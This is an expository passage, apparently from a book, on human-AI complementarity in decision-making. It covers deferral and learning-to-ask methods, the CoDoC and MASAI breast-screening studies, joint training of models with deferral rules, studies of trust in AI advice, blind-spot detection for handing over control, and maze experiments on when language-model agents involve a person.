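When a system defers, it discards what the model has inferred. Pugnana and colleagues show how much accuracy this can lose. In a version of their example, a patient has one of four equally likely illnesses, A, B, C or D. The model has the vital signs, which narrow the choice to A or C. The doctor hears the patient's history, which narrows it to A or B. Each has to pick between two illnesses and is right half the time, so every deferral rule leaves the team at 50%. If the doctor told the model which illnesses the history rules out, the model could identify A with certainty.

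An alternative to ordinary deferral, called learning to ask, uses two models. One answers without help, and the other also receives information from a person. For each case, a selector decides whether using the second model is worth the extra effort. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the person provides an answer and the second model repeats it.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. When a simulated doctor told the system only whether the patient was healthy, learning to ask did no better than deferral, and every method barely beat the doctor alone. When the system instead received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, it was up to about five percentage points more accurate than deferral. But it beat both the doctor and the model only when it asked for this information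 on at least 95% of the X-rays, which would save almost no labour. Because the shares pooled several physicians' opinions, some of the gain may come from consulting more doctors.

### What the rejector has to know

Nalisnick and colleagues (2026) prove how much a rejector must know to divide cases perfectly. In their theorem, the model and the person are fixed. The rejector sees the case and the model's output, estimates the person's chance of being right, and sends her the case if this estimate is higher than the model's confidence. The estimate is calibrated relative to some grouping of cases, so within each group it equals her average accuracy. The theorem states that such a rejector makes the fewest possible mistakes if, and only if, no group mixes cases on which she is better with cases on which the model is better. (It leaves out exact ties.)

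An example with 100 scans illustrates the proof. The model has an 80% chance of being right on each scan and always states 80% confidence. Fifty of the scans show calcium deposits, and the radiologist is right on 95% of these and 60% of the rest. A rejector that puts all 100 scans in one group estimates her accuracy at 77.5%. This is below 80%, so the model keeps every scan and gets 80 right on average. A rejector that separates the two kinds sends her the scans with deposits, and the team gets 47.5 + 40 = 87.5 right on average. Each case sent to the less accurate member lowers the team's expected score by the difference between the two members' chances of being right, and a rejector that makes one decision for a mixed group must send some cases to the less accurate member.

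The more specialised the person's skill, the finer the groups must be. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that a rejector that can distinguish such fine groups might make the person unnecessary, because it would have learned what she knows. But the theorem does not require the rejector to have her knowledge. In the example, it only has to detect calcium deposits, which is far easier than deciding whether they indicate cancer.

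Hidden information is a more serious problem. Suppose the model is again right about 80% of 100 scans, and the rejector cannot distinguish the scans from one another. Half of the patients have had breast surgery, and the radiologist knows from their files that the shadow on the scan is probably a scar. She is right about 97% of these patients and 69% of the others. The rejector can use only her average of 83%, so it sends her all 100 scans, and she gets 83 right. Sending her only the patients who have had surgery would give 48.5 + 40 = 88.5 correct answers, but no rule based on the scans and the model's output can identify those patients.

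Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the shortfall disappears only if the hidden information never changes who is better. If the radiologist were right about 97% of one group and 85% of the other, the system should send her every scan anyway. Deferral can still help despite a shortfall, since 83% is more than 80%. But the information that lets a person beat an ideal model is also hidden from the rejector, which can prevent it from finding the cases where she does better.

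The theorem assumes that the rejector's estimates are already calibrated, which is hard to achieve or even to check, so real systems will usually do worse. Nalisnick and colleagues did not test the delegation result on people's decisions. They recommend giving the rejector both the case and the model's output, as Madras and colleagues did but most later designs do not. They consider merging a person's answer with the model's more natural than delegation when the person has a lot of private information. But merging requires the person to look at every case, which gives up the labour that deferral was meant to save. A hospital could also enter the surgical history into the system so that it is no longer hidden.

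### Deferral in breast screening: CoDoC

In 2023, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google published a deferral system for medicine called CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. It works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and learns from the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis for each past case. It estimates at which scores the AI is more or less reliable than the clinicians. It then accepts the AI's answer or leaves the case to the clinicians, depending on the score.

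Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on records from British breast screening, where two radiologists read each case and a further opinion settles disagreements. At the same rate of missed cancers, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tests on tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems.

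CoDoC does not use the image itself, so it treats all scans with the same score alike. Scans with the same score may well include some that clinicians handle better and others that the AI handles better, in which case some of the possible gain is lost, by the theorem of Nalisnick and colleagues. CoDoC's results, like the Norwegian figures on AI triage, come from replaying old decisions.

A rule based on scores can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of another Google system, which reads mammograms. The researchers first ran it on 115,973 past mammograms and then, without affecting the women's care, on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the system needed new thresholds.

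### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on letting AI decide how many radiologists read each mammogram comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

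The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The table adds the detection rates from an earlier analysis, as given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*:

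| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. At two readings per woman, 100 women would need 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves about 112, so roughly one examination in eight had a second reader.

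The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's headline refers to the 82 interval cancers with AI support, compared with 93 without. This difference could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did. There were also fewer large and aggressive interval cancers with AI support, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description.

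The increase in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, here 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%, and it rose mainly because screening found more cancers. It would also rise if the AI helped to find cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The European position paper considers this unlikely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. If finding them early prevents later disease, the number of interval cancers should eventually fall too, but the trial was not large enough to settle this.

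In MASAI, unlike in learned deferral, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never made the final decision. The AI decided how many people would read an examination, whereas a rejector decides whether anyone will. The sorting rule also used only the AI's risk score, not an estimate of where radiologists make mistakes. A learned rule might assign one reader to an obvious cancer with a high score and two to a lower-scoring scan of a kind that radiologists often misjudge.

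Such scans may be fairly common among the cancers that matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the AI on past examinations. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of those interval cancers to a single reader. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but did no better on interval cancers. Some of the interval cancers may not have been visible yet, in which case a second reader would not have helped.

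The MASAI trial tested the AI's sorting and its marks on the images together, so their effects cannot be separated. Radiologists with this AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with much less work. But the trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists with AI did better than the AI would have done by itself, which complementarity also requires.

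## Training a model to cover human weaknesses

Even a perfect rejector cannot correct the errors that a model and a person share. To reduce these, the engineer has to change the model, and Wilder and colleagues proposed training it to improve the team's performance. A model of limited capacity, which can represent only fairly simple patterns, will get some cases wrong however long it trains. The team does better if these errors fall on cases that a person will handle anyway.

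A small model might be able to learn only one of two patterns. The first would let it correctly classify 30 of 100 slides, but pathologists nearly always read those 30 correctly. The second would let it correctly classify 20 slides that pathologists often misread. Ordinary training favours the first pattern because it covers more slides, but the second may well be more useful if a pathologist is available to read the rest.

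### One loss for the whole team

Engineers usually work in two stages. They train the model to be as accurate as possible, and then, with the model fixed, they build the rule that decides when to ask a person. Under joint training, they adjust both at once to improve the result of the team. For a single case, Wilder and colleagues define this result as

team utility = q × (score with the person's answer − c) + (1 − q) × score of the model alone,

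where q is 1 if the system asks the person and 0 if it does not, and c is the cost of asking. The score can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it can penalise some mistakes more than others.

To get a loss smooth enough for training, Wilder and colleagues let q take any value between 0 and 1. They first tried adding the two losses in proportion to q, but training was often unstable. It worked better to blend the two answers and then measure the loss of the blend:

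loss = ℓ(correct label, q × person's answer + (1 − q) × model's probabilities) + c × q.

The person's recorded answer counts as a probability of 1 for the label she chose, and ℓ can be any standard loss. The following invented figures use the negative logarithm and leave out the cost of asking:

| Chance of asking (q) | Person's recorded answer | Loss if the model gives the correct label 20% | Loss if it gives 60% | Reduction |
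|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | 1.27 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | right | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 3.91 | 2.81 | 1.10 |

When the system will almost certainly ask a person who is right, a better model hardly reduces the loss, so training can use the model's capacity on other cases. With this particular loss function, a better model reduces the loss a great deal when the person is wrong, and so does a lower q. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the cases that people get wrong and the system to stop asking about them.

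Once in use, the system asks the person if (1 − q) times the model's highest probability is less than q, so it may ask because q is high or because the model is unsure. Wilder and colleagues also tried training another model to combine the person's answer with the case, but adopting the person's answer worked better.

### What an answer is worth

Their other method estimates the value of asking the person before the system asks. It uses three models. The first predicts the correct label from the case, the second predicts the person's answer from the case, and the third predicts the correct label from the case and the person's answer together.

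The program gives the scan from the opening section a 30% chance of showing cancer. The radiologist says "cancer" for 80% of the scans that show it and for 10% of those that do not. Without her, the best answer is "no cancer", which has a 70% chance of being right. With her answer, the system's chance of being right would be 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.87. Asking her would raise that chance by 0.87 − 0.70 = 0.17, so the system should ask if the cost of asking is lower than that. If the program had given the scan only a 5% chance of cancer, her saying "cancer" would raise this to about 30%. The best answer would still be "no cancer" whatever she said, so asking her would be worth nothing.

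In the two-stage version, engineers train the three models separately. In the joint version, they run this calculation for every training case, with smooth approximations in place of the all-or-nothing choices, and adjust all three models to reduce the blended loss. They also recalibrate the models at intervals, because the calculation depends on probabilities that match how often the outcomes actually occur.

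### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on recorded human answers. In one task, the system had to sort images from Galaxy Zoo into five classes, with 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. The human answer was one volunteer's label, and the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers.

The other task, from the CAMELYON16 competition, was to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A panel of pathologists had read 127 slides under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers. A large image network first marked suspicious areas on each slide. The models under test then used a few features of these areas, such as the size of the largest.

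The table shows how much lower the value-of-asking method's loss was with joint training than with two-stage training. Loss is the error rate plus the cost of asking, and the ranges cover different costs of asking. The number of layers and units in a network roughly indicates its capacity.

| Task | Model | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | one layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
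| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | one layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| CAMELYON16 | two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

The gains shrank as the models grew, and nearly disappeared for the largest model on CAMELYON16. The method that learns q directly followed the same pattern on CAMELYON16, where joint training reduced the loss by up to 15% with 20 units but made no difference with 50. On Galaxy Zoo, however, the reduction grew with model size, from 10–15% with one layer to 29% with two.

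Joint training also helped more when some errors mattered more than others. When Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, jointly training the two-layer version of the direct method reduced the loss by up to 10%, although it had made no difference when both errors counted equally.

Patterns in the pathologists' mistakes on CAMELYON16 help explain the improvement. Over 68% of the mistakes fell in a region that held just 10% of the slides and could be identified from two image features. In this region, the two-stage model had an error rate of 0.29, while the jointly trained model made no errors. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors on another group of slides, which the pathologists read almost perfectly.

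This is the behaviour that Wilder and colleagues wanted, but the sample and the effect are both small. Ten per cent of 127 slides is about 13, so the improvement on those slides is roughly four slides, and the overall loss fell by only 2%. Several of the differences between the value-of-asking models on this task could be due to chance. The Galaxy Zoo results are based on much more data. In one of the five galaxy classes, the jointly trained model was less accurate than the two-stage model when it worked alone but more accurate when it could ask people.

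### Do larger models need joint training?

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, explain why the gains should shrink. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that a family of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in every possible way, but not any four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

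Charusaie and colleagues compare the error rates of two-stage and joint training for problems with two labels, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They look for the data and the person that make the difference between the two as large as possible, and prove that

1 / (d + 1) ≤ largest difference ≤ r / d,

where d is the VC dimension of the model and r is that of the rejector. (The upper limit applies to the most favourable families of models with those dimensions.) If r is 3 and d is 9, two-stage training can cost between 10 and 33 percentage points of accuracy in the worst case. If d is 2,999, it can cost at most 0.1 points. A model with enough capacity does not have to give up some cases to get others right, so it gains little from information about which cases a person can handle.

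They also ran an experiment on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who was always right on five classes and guessed on the other five. The advantage of joint training fell as they enlarged the model, which matches the theorem's prediction.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, use a small example to show how training a model alone can go wrong. A shop wants to send a promotion only to customers who will respond to it. Its model can only divide customers with a straight line, but no straight line separates all those who respond from those who do not. If the shop trains the model alone, the model draws a line with errors on both sides. The rule for when to ask a costly human expert, which is also a straight line, then cannot isolate the errors and may send every customer to the expert. If the shop trains the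 model and the rule together, the model can learn to handle one half of the customers well and leave the other half to the expert. Gao and colleagues note that training the model first and the rule second does just as well if the first stage happens to produce the same line.

Joint training also needs more human answers, because it can learn only from cases that the person has already judged. Two-stage training can train the model on every case with a known answer and needs the person's judgements only for the rejector. In the experiment with photographs, two-stage training was more accurate when few images had the expert's answer. Charusaie and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that chooses which cases to show the person. It keeps a set of possible descriptions of where she makes mistakes, asks her only about cases on which these descriptions disagree, and discards the descriptions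 that turn out to be wrong. Cutting the system's target error from 10% to 1% then roughly doubles the number of answers needed, whereas with randomly chosen cases the number could grow more than a hundredfold. The proof of this result assumes that one of the descriptions fits her mistakes exactly, which is unlikely for a real radiologist.

The models in these experiments were all far smaller than the large language and vision models of 2026. If the theorem is a good guide, an engineer with a very large model loses little by training it for accuracy and adding a deferral rule afterwards. Charusaie and colleagues point out that this does not make the person unnecessary.

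However, the theorem assumes unlimited data. With a few hundred slides, a very flexible model can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones, so engineers have to limit its effective capacity and again choose which cases it should get right. Size alone also does not make a model's errors different from a person's. In Byun and Wilder's forecasting data, GPT-5 and human forecasters tended to err in the same direction. More data and capacity should remove such errors if the input contains enough information to find the right answer, but without that information, joint training cannot remove them either.

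### When the person sees the model's mistakes

In Wilder and colleagues' systems, the person sees only the cases the system sends her. Under assistance, she sees the model's advice on every case. A model trained to complement her will make many of its mistakes on cases she finds easy, and she will notice them. She may conclude that the model is unreliable and ignore it on the hard cases, where it does well.

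Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, found this reaction in real people. Their 300 participants judged whether a simulated AI had correctly named shapes or animals, some familiar (a cat, a rectangle) and some not (a markhor, an invented shape). Nobody told them how accurate the AI was. When it began to misname familiar things, they also agreed with it less often about unfamiliar ones. When its accuracy recovered, their trust recovered only in part. Judging the AI by familiar cases is sensible if it is about equally good at everything, but misleading if engineers have trained it to be good only at what people find hard.

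Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built the person's use of advice into training. In their model, she either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the case costs λ points of effort. If she is right with probability a and acts rationally, she accepts whenever the AI's confidence is at least

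a − λ / (1 + β).

The threshold is 75% if she is always right, β is 1 and λ is 0.5. When the AI's confidence is below the threshold, she ignores its answer, so its accuracy in those cases doesn't affect the team. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximize the team's expected utility, which can mean accepting more errors below the threshold to get more correct answers above it.

Bansal and colleagues tested this on four real datasets about loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected utility usually rose, and on the hospital data it went from 0.694 to 0.760, while the model's accuracy fell slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7%. But a correct answer adds more to expected utility at 99% confidence than at 76%, even though the person accepts both. When they counted the points that the team would actually have earned, training for accuracy gave better results on all four datasets,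 for both kinds of model they tried. On the hospital data, the team earned 0.800 with the model trained for accuracy and 0.765 with the one trained for expected utility. These tests used a formula in place of a real person, and the main comparison assumed that the person never made a mistake.

### A test with live people

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, used a simpler method and tested it on live people. They assumed that people follow advice when unsure of their own answer, so in training they weighted each image by 1 minus the estimated human confidence. This made errors count for more on images that people found hard. They estimated confidence from how much people in a pilot study agreed with one another about each image.

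The task was to sort photographs into five kinds of everyday object and five breeds of dog. The 130 participants each classified 18 images with advice from either a standard AI or the complementary one that Mahmood and colleagues had trained with the weights. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| | Person alone | Standard AI alone | Team with standard AI | Complementary AI alone | Team with complementary AI |
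|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 82% | 63% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| All images | 66% | 73% | 68% | 67% | 75% |

The complementary AI was less accurate overall than the standard AI, but its team scored seven points higher, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Only the team with the complementary AI did better than people alone and either AI alone. The figures for people alone come from the pilot study, which used different images, so the comparison with them is less exact.

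Participants showed little sign of losing trust in the complementary AI. They mostly ignored its bad advice about objects. On dogs, their accuracy was seven points below the AI's own, compared with six points for the standard AI. However, eighteen images may be too few for people to lose trust in an adviser.

A more basic problem with the experiment is that Mahmood and colleagues stopped training both AIs at about the level of human accuracy, because a fully trained AI would have been so accurate that people could add little. The study shows that live people can benefit from an AI that is weak where they are strong, but on this task a fully trained ordinary AI might have beaten every team in the table.

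### Two models in place of one

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, take the loss of trust as their starting point. In their model of the person, she keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is not, she follows the AI with a probability of

1 − (share of her confident cases on which the AI disagrees with her).

Disagreement lowers this probability even if the AI is right and she is wrong.

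Suppose a person is right on half of the cases where she is unsure, and a complementary AI is right on 80% of them. Suppose also that she follows the AI on these cases as often as it agrees with her on the cases where she is confident. If the AI disagrees with her on 40% of her confident cases, she follows it on 60% of the unsure ones, and the team gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68% of the unsure cases right. If an AI with the same accuracy disagreed on only 5% of her confident cases, the team would get 78.5% right.

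Amin and colleagues prove that a single model may be unable to achieve both high agreement with a person and high accuracy on the cases where she is unsure. Their proof covers a simple family of models in which these two aims pull the parameters in opposite directions. As such a model approaches the best possible agreement, each further adjustment adds almost no agreement but still reduces accuracy on those cases, so the accuracy lost per unit of agreement gained grows without limit.

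They propose training two models instead. The aligned model learns to reproduce people's answers on cases where people are confident, and the complementary model learns the correct answers on cases where people are not. For each new case, the person sees the answer of whichever model is more confident, so the system does not need information about her confidence. The team is nearly as accurate as it would be with that information if two conditions hold. The aligned model must be the more confident one on every case she is sure about. On any case where she is unsure but the aligned model is still the more confident one, it must be nearly as accurate as the complementary model.

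Amin and colleagues tested the pair on the same kinds of photographs, using simulated decisions based on 4,644 recorded human answers. The simulated person was right 65.1% of the time when working alone:

| AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
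| Both models, more confident one answers | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The pair of models gave the highest team accuracy, but the team did not achieve complementarity, because the two models were more accurate without the simulated person (82.6%). The simulated person did achieve complementarity when teamed with only the complementary model or with the single model trained for the team, though team accuracy was lower.

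The comparison also favours the pair of models. Amin and colleagues again stopped training at about human accuracy, but applied this limit to each model separately, and the pair was about 13 points more accurate than the standard AI. Some of the team's gain probably comes from this extra accuracy rather than greater trust. Two models and a rule for choosing between them amount to one larger model, so the conflict that Amin and colleagues describe may be another effect of limited capacity.

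The simulated person followed exactly the trust rule that the pair was designed for. A real person might react differently to an AI that agrees with her whenever she is confident. The design also does not correct her confident mistakes, because the aligned model learns to repeat them.

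## Blind spots and handing over control during a task

The systems described so far deal with separate cases. Whether the radiologist or the program reads one scan has no effect on the next. Driving a car, however, is one long task in which every action changes the situation that follows. In joint execution, a person and an agent share such a task, and control may have to pass between them many times. The right moment to hand over is usually before a mistake, when nothing seems wrong yet.

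### What counts as a blind spot

A driving agent might learn to drive perfectly in a simulator that has cars and trucks but no ambulances. When an ambulance comes up behind it on a real road, its sensors may well register the flashing lights, but the agent learned to ignore such lights because nothing in the simulator depended on them. It treats the ambulance like any other large vehicle and keeps driving instead of pulling over.

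Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, define a blind spot by how much the mistake costs. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. A state can belong to the agent's blind spot only if

value of the best action − value of the agent's action > ε,

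where ε is a threshold that separates costly mistakes from trivial ones. Suppose ε is 5. If pulling over for the ambulance is worth 10 points and driving on is worth −40, the gap is 50, far above the threshold. If the agent overtakes a truck a little late, which is worth 9 points instead of 10, the gap is only 1. The same formula defines a person's blind spots, with her action in place of the agent's. She may recognise ambulances at once but drive badly among large trucks on a motorway.

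Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term "blind spot" for a cluster of systematic errors. In the agent's case, these errors share a cause, which is something it learned to ignore. A driver who sneezes and drifts out of her lane has made a random error that could have happened on any road, so it is not a blind spot, however serious the result. A blind spot also differs from uncertainty that the agent can detect. In thick fog, an agent's confidence may fall, and a rule based on confidence would then hand control to the person. With the ambulance, the agent's confidence stays high because the scene resembles thousands it has handled well. More practice in the same simulator would not help, since the simulator has no ambulances.

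### Learning from a perfect helper

The same researchers had first studied an easier version of the problem in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), where a helper called an oracle always knows the right action. The agent cannot perceive the missing feature at all, so a road with an ambulance looks identical to the same road with a van. A situation counts as a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to the agent.

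This makes an objection from the oracle stronger evidence than an approval. Suppose the agent meets "large vehicle close behind" twenty times, and the oracle approves of its action nineteen times but objects once, because of an ambulance. That objection is enough to mark a blind spot, but even twenty approvals would not have proved the situation safe, because the next vehicle could still be an ambulance. If the agent only watches the oracle drive, even a disagreement is weak evidence of a blind spot, because the oracle may brake where the agent would change lanes, and both actions may be safe.

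Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore estimated how unreliable the feedback was before training a classifier to predict blind spots in situations the oracle had not covered. In two games, the classifier found blind spots better than simpler methods, and the agent could use it to ask for help only where it was likely to go wrong. Direct corrections of the agent's actions were informative, but demonstrations sometimes missed important errors, perhaps because an expert rarely gets into situations where the agent fails. In the later journal version, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues relaxed the assumptions that the helper is perfect and that the agent is perfect in its simulator. They report that the classifiers did better without these assumptions.

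### When both partners have blind spots

In the 2019 study, the person also has blind spots. The researchers had plentiful data from the agent's experience in the simulator, including the value of each action, and a small set of demonstrations by the person, recorded in conditions where she is comfortable, such as roads without large trucks. Neither source contained the correct actions for the real world. This is a harder starting point than in learning to defer, which trains on past cases with known answers. The method has to work mainly from disagreements between the person and the agent.

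It first trains a simple model to imitate the demonstrations by predicting the person's action from everything the agent's sensors can register. The features that help with this prediction are probably the ones the person responds to. For example, flashing lights would help because she pulls over when she sees them, but the colour of the trees would not, even if trees were green in the simulator and red in the real world.

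The method then removes features that add nothing to what the agent already uses. For example, if the agent measures the distance to the car in front with a proximity sensor, a camera that detects the same car is redundant. The method drops one feature at a time, retrains the imitation model and leaves the feature out if the predictions are no less accurate. This produces a short list of features that matter to the person but that the agent has learned to ignore.

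With this list, the method can label each recorded state by comparing the agent's action with the action that the imitation model predicts for the person:

| Source of the state | Comparison of the two actions | Label for the agent | Label for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | the person's is much worse | safe | blind spot |
| Simulator | the person's is about as good | safe | safe |
| Demonstration | they agree | safe | safe |
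| Demonstration | they differ, and an ignored feature is present | blind spot | safe |
| Demonstration | they differ, and no ignored feature is present | safe | blind spot |

The first two rows depend on the agent acting perfectly in its simulator, which the method assumes. In the last two rows, nobody knows who was right, so the method uses the ignored features as a clue. If the person pulls over and there are flashing lights, she probably knows something the agent doesn't. If she swerves on an empty road, she has probably made a mistake. Such random mistakes are not strictly blind spots, but labelling them that way teaches the system to prefer the agent where the person is unreliable.

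### How common each kind of blind spot is

Training directly on these labels would give too much weight to human blind spots, because the simulator can produce millions of states while the person may have driven for only an hour. The method therefore first estimates how common each kind of situation is in the real world. Let *h* be the share of real situations in which only the person has a blind spot, *a* the share in which only the agent has one, and *n* the share in which neither does.

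Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the simulator contains only situations of the first and last kinds, in realistic proportions to each other. They make the matching assumption for the demonstrations, with agent blind spots in place of human ones. Suppose that 25% of the simulator states have the label "human blind spot" and 40% of the demonstration states have the label "agent blind spot". Then

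h / (h + n) = 0.25,  a / (a + n) = 0.4,  and  a + h + n = 1.

The first equation gives h = n/3, and the second gives a = 2n/3. The three shares add up to 2n, which must equal 1, so n is one half, h is one sixth and a is one third. Of all real situations, either partner could act in half, the person should be in control in a third, and the agent should be in control in a sixth.

The program resamples the labelled states to match these shares and trains two classifiers. One estimates the probability that a state is a blind spot for the agent, and the other estimates it for the person. During the task, the system runs both at every step and gives control to whichever partner has the lower probability. If the probabilities are equal, the agent acts. If an ambulance is behind the car, the estimates might be 80% for the agent and 5% for the person, so the person drives.

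The accuracy of the shares depends on the assumption about proportions. If the person recorded her demonstrations on country roads, where ambulances are rare, the method will underestimate how often the agent needs her in a city.

### Falling fruit and simulated motorways

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple computer games. In Catcher, the player moves left or right to catch falling fruit. The agent had trained on red and blue fruit of a single size, so it had learned to ignore size. Its partner had trained on large and small blue fruit. As a result, the agent had a blind spot for large blue fruit and its partner had one for small red fruit. In the other game, the player steers through traffic on a three-lane motorway. The agent's blind spots were states with ambulances nearby, and its partner's were states with trucks nearby.

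In both games, teams using the learned hand-over rule earned far more reward than either partner alone. They did almost as well as teams using an "optimal" rule, which was trained in the target world itself with access to the reward. The learned rule left the agent in control more often than the optimal rule did. On the motorway, all results got worse as ambulances became more common, because a car boxed in by ambulances may have no safe move.

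The search for ignored features mattered in another test, where the simulator had green trees and the target world had red ones. When the researchers skipped the search and trained the classifiers on every feature, the system associated red trees with the agent's blind spots. Because red trees were everywhere, it always gave the partner control. With the search, it learned to ignore the trees and, given enough demonstrations, did nearly as well as the optimal rule.

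The researchers also made the partner on the motorway choose wrong actions at random. Results fell, but the learned rule still did better than the agent or the partner alone. It also did better than the optimal rule, which was trained with a partner who made no random errors. The learned rule gave the agent control wherever both could act, so the partner had fewer chances to make a mistake.

These teams achieved complementarity by the definition used for classifiers, but the experiments nearly guaranteed that it was possible. Instead of a person, the researchers used a program they had trained by reinforcement learning in a restricted version of the game. They also excluded situations in which both partners have a blind spot, which ruled out the shared systematic errors described in earlier sections. Such errors would occur on a real road, and the rule doesn't account for them. If the estimated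 probability of a blind spot is 90% for the agent and 95% for the person, the agent keeps driving, although it might be better to stop the car.

The method also needs some feature that correlates with the blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a noisy sensor that detects 30% of ambulances, in which case the system could hand over control only for the ambulances it detects. In both games, handing over is immediate and has no penalty. A real driver who has been reading her messages needs time to look up and understand the traffic, so a system that switches control at every step could create new dangers.

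The researchers could have used the demonstrations to teach the agent to pull over, but they argue that it takes much less data to learn where an agent fails than to learn what it should do instead. An agent with poor sensors may also be able to recognise a dangerous region but not to act correctly in it.

### Whose turn is it?

In these games, a separate rule decides who is in control. Language models that act as agents, by writing code or using other software, usually have to decide for themselves when to involve a person. Several studies from 2026 examined whether the models do so at the right moments.

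Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, used a small maze in which a model and a person each control one piece. The team wins when either piece reaches the exit, and it should take as few turns as possible. On each turn, the model can move its own piece or give the turn to the person, with or without recommending a direction. The person can ignore the recommendation. The researchers varied which piece started closer to the exit. The shortest route was always five moves, and when the starting distances differed, the farther piece was seven moves away.

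They tested four models in 480 games, with 40 games for each model and starting position. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first turn, along with how many mazes it solved by itself in a separate test:

| Model | Solved alone | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
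| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three models that could solve the maze alone involved the person mainly when that was useful. Command R, the weakest, showed no such pattern. Over all three positions, it gave away about 43% of first turns, compared with about 28% for the two best models. If Li and colleagues had reported only these overall rates, Command R would have looked about as cooperative as the others, but a high rate can also mean that a model cannot do the task.

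No model ever gave away the first turn without a recommendation. The set-up offers a simpler explanation for this than reluctance to give up control. Each model could see the whole maze, and Li and colleagues told it that its teammate could see only a small area. They never mentioned that the teammate was human. Under these conditions, giving advice has no downside and often helps.

The person in this game has a better-placed piece but no knowledge that the model lacks. The model only has to count the steps on two routes, which is much easier than detecting gaps in its own knowledge. The players were four of the study's authors, who knew what it was about. With so few players and only ten mazes, GPT 5.6 Sol's figure of 82.5% has a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 100%.

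### When part of the instructions is missing

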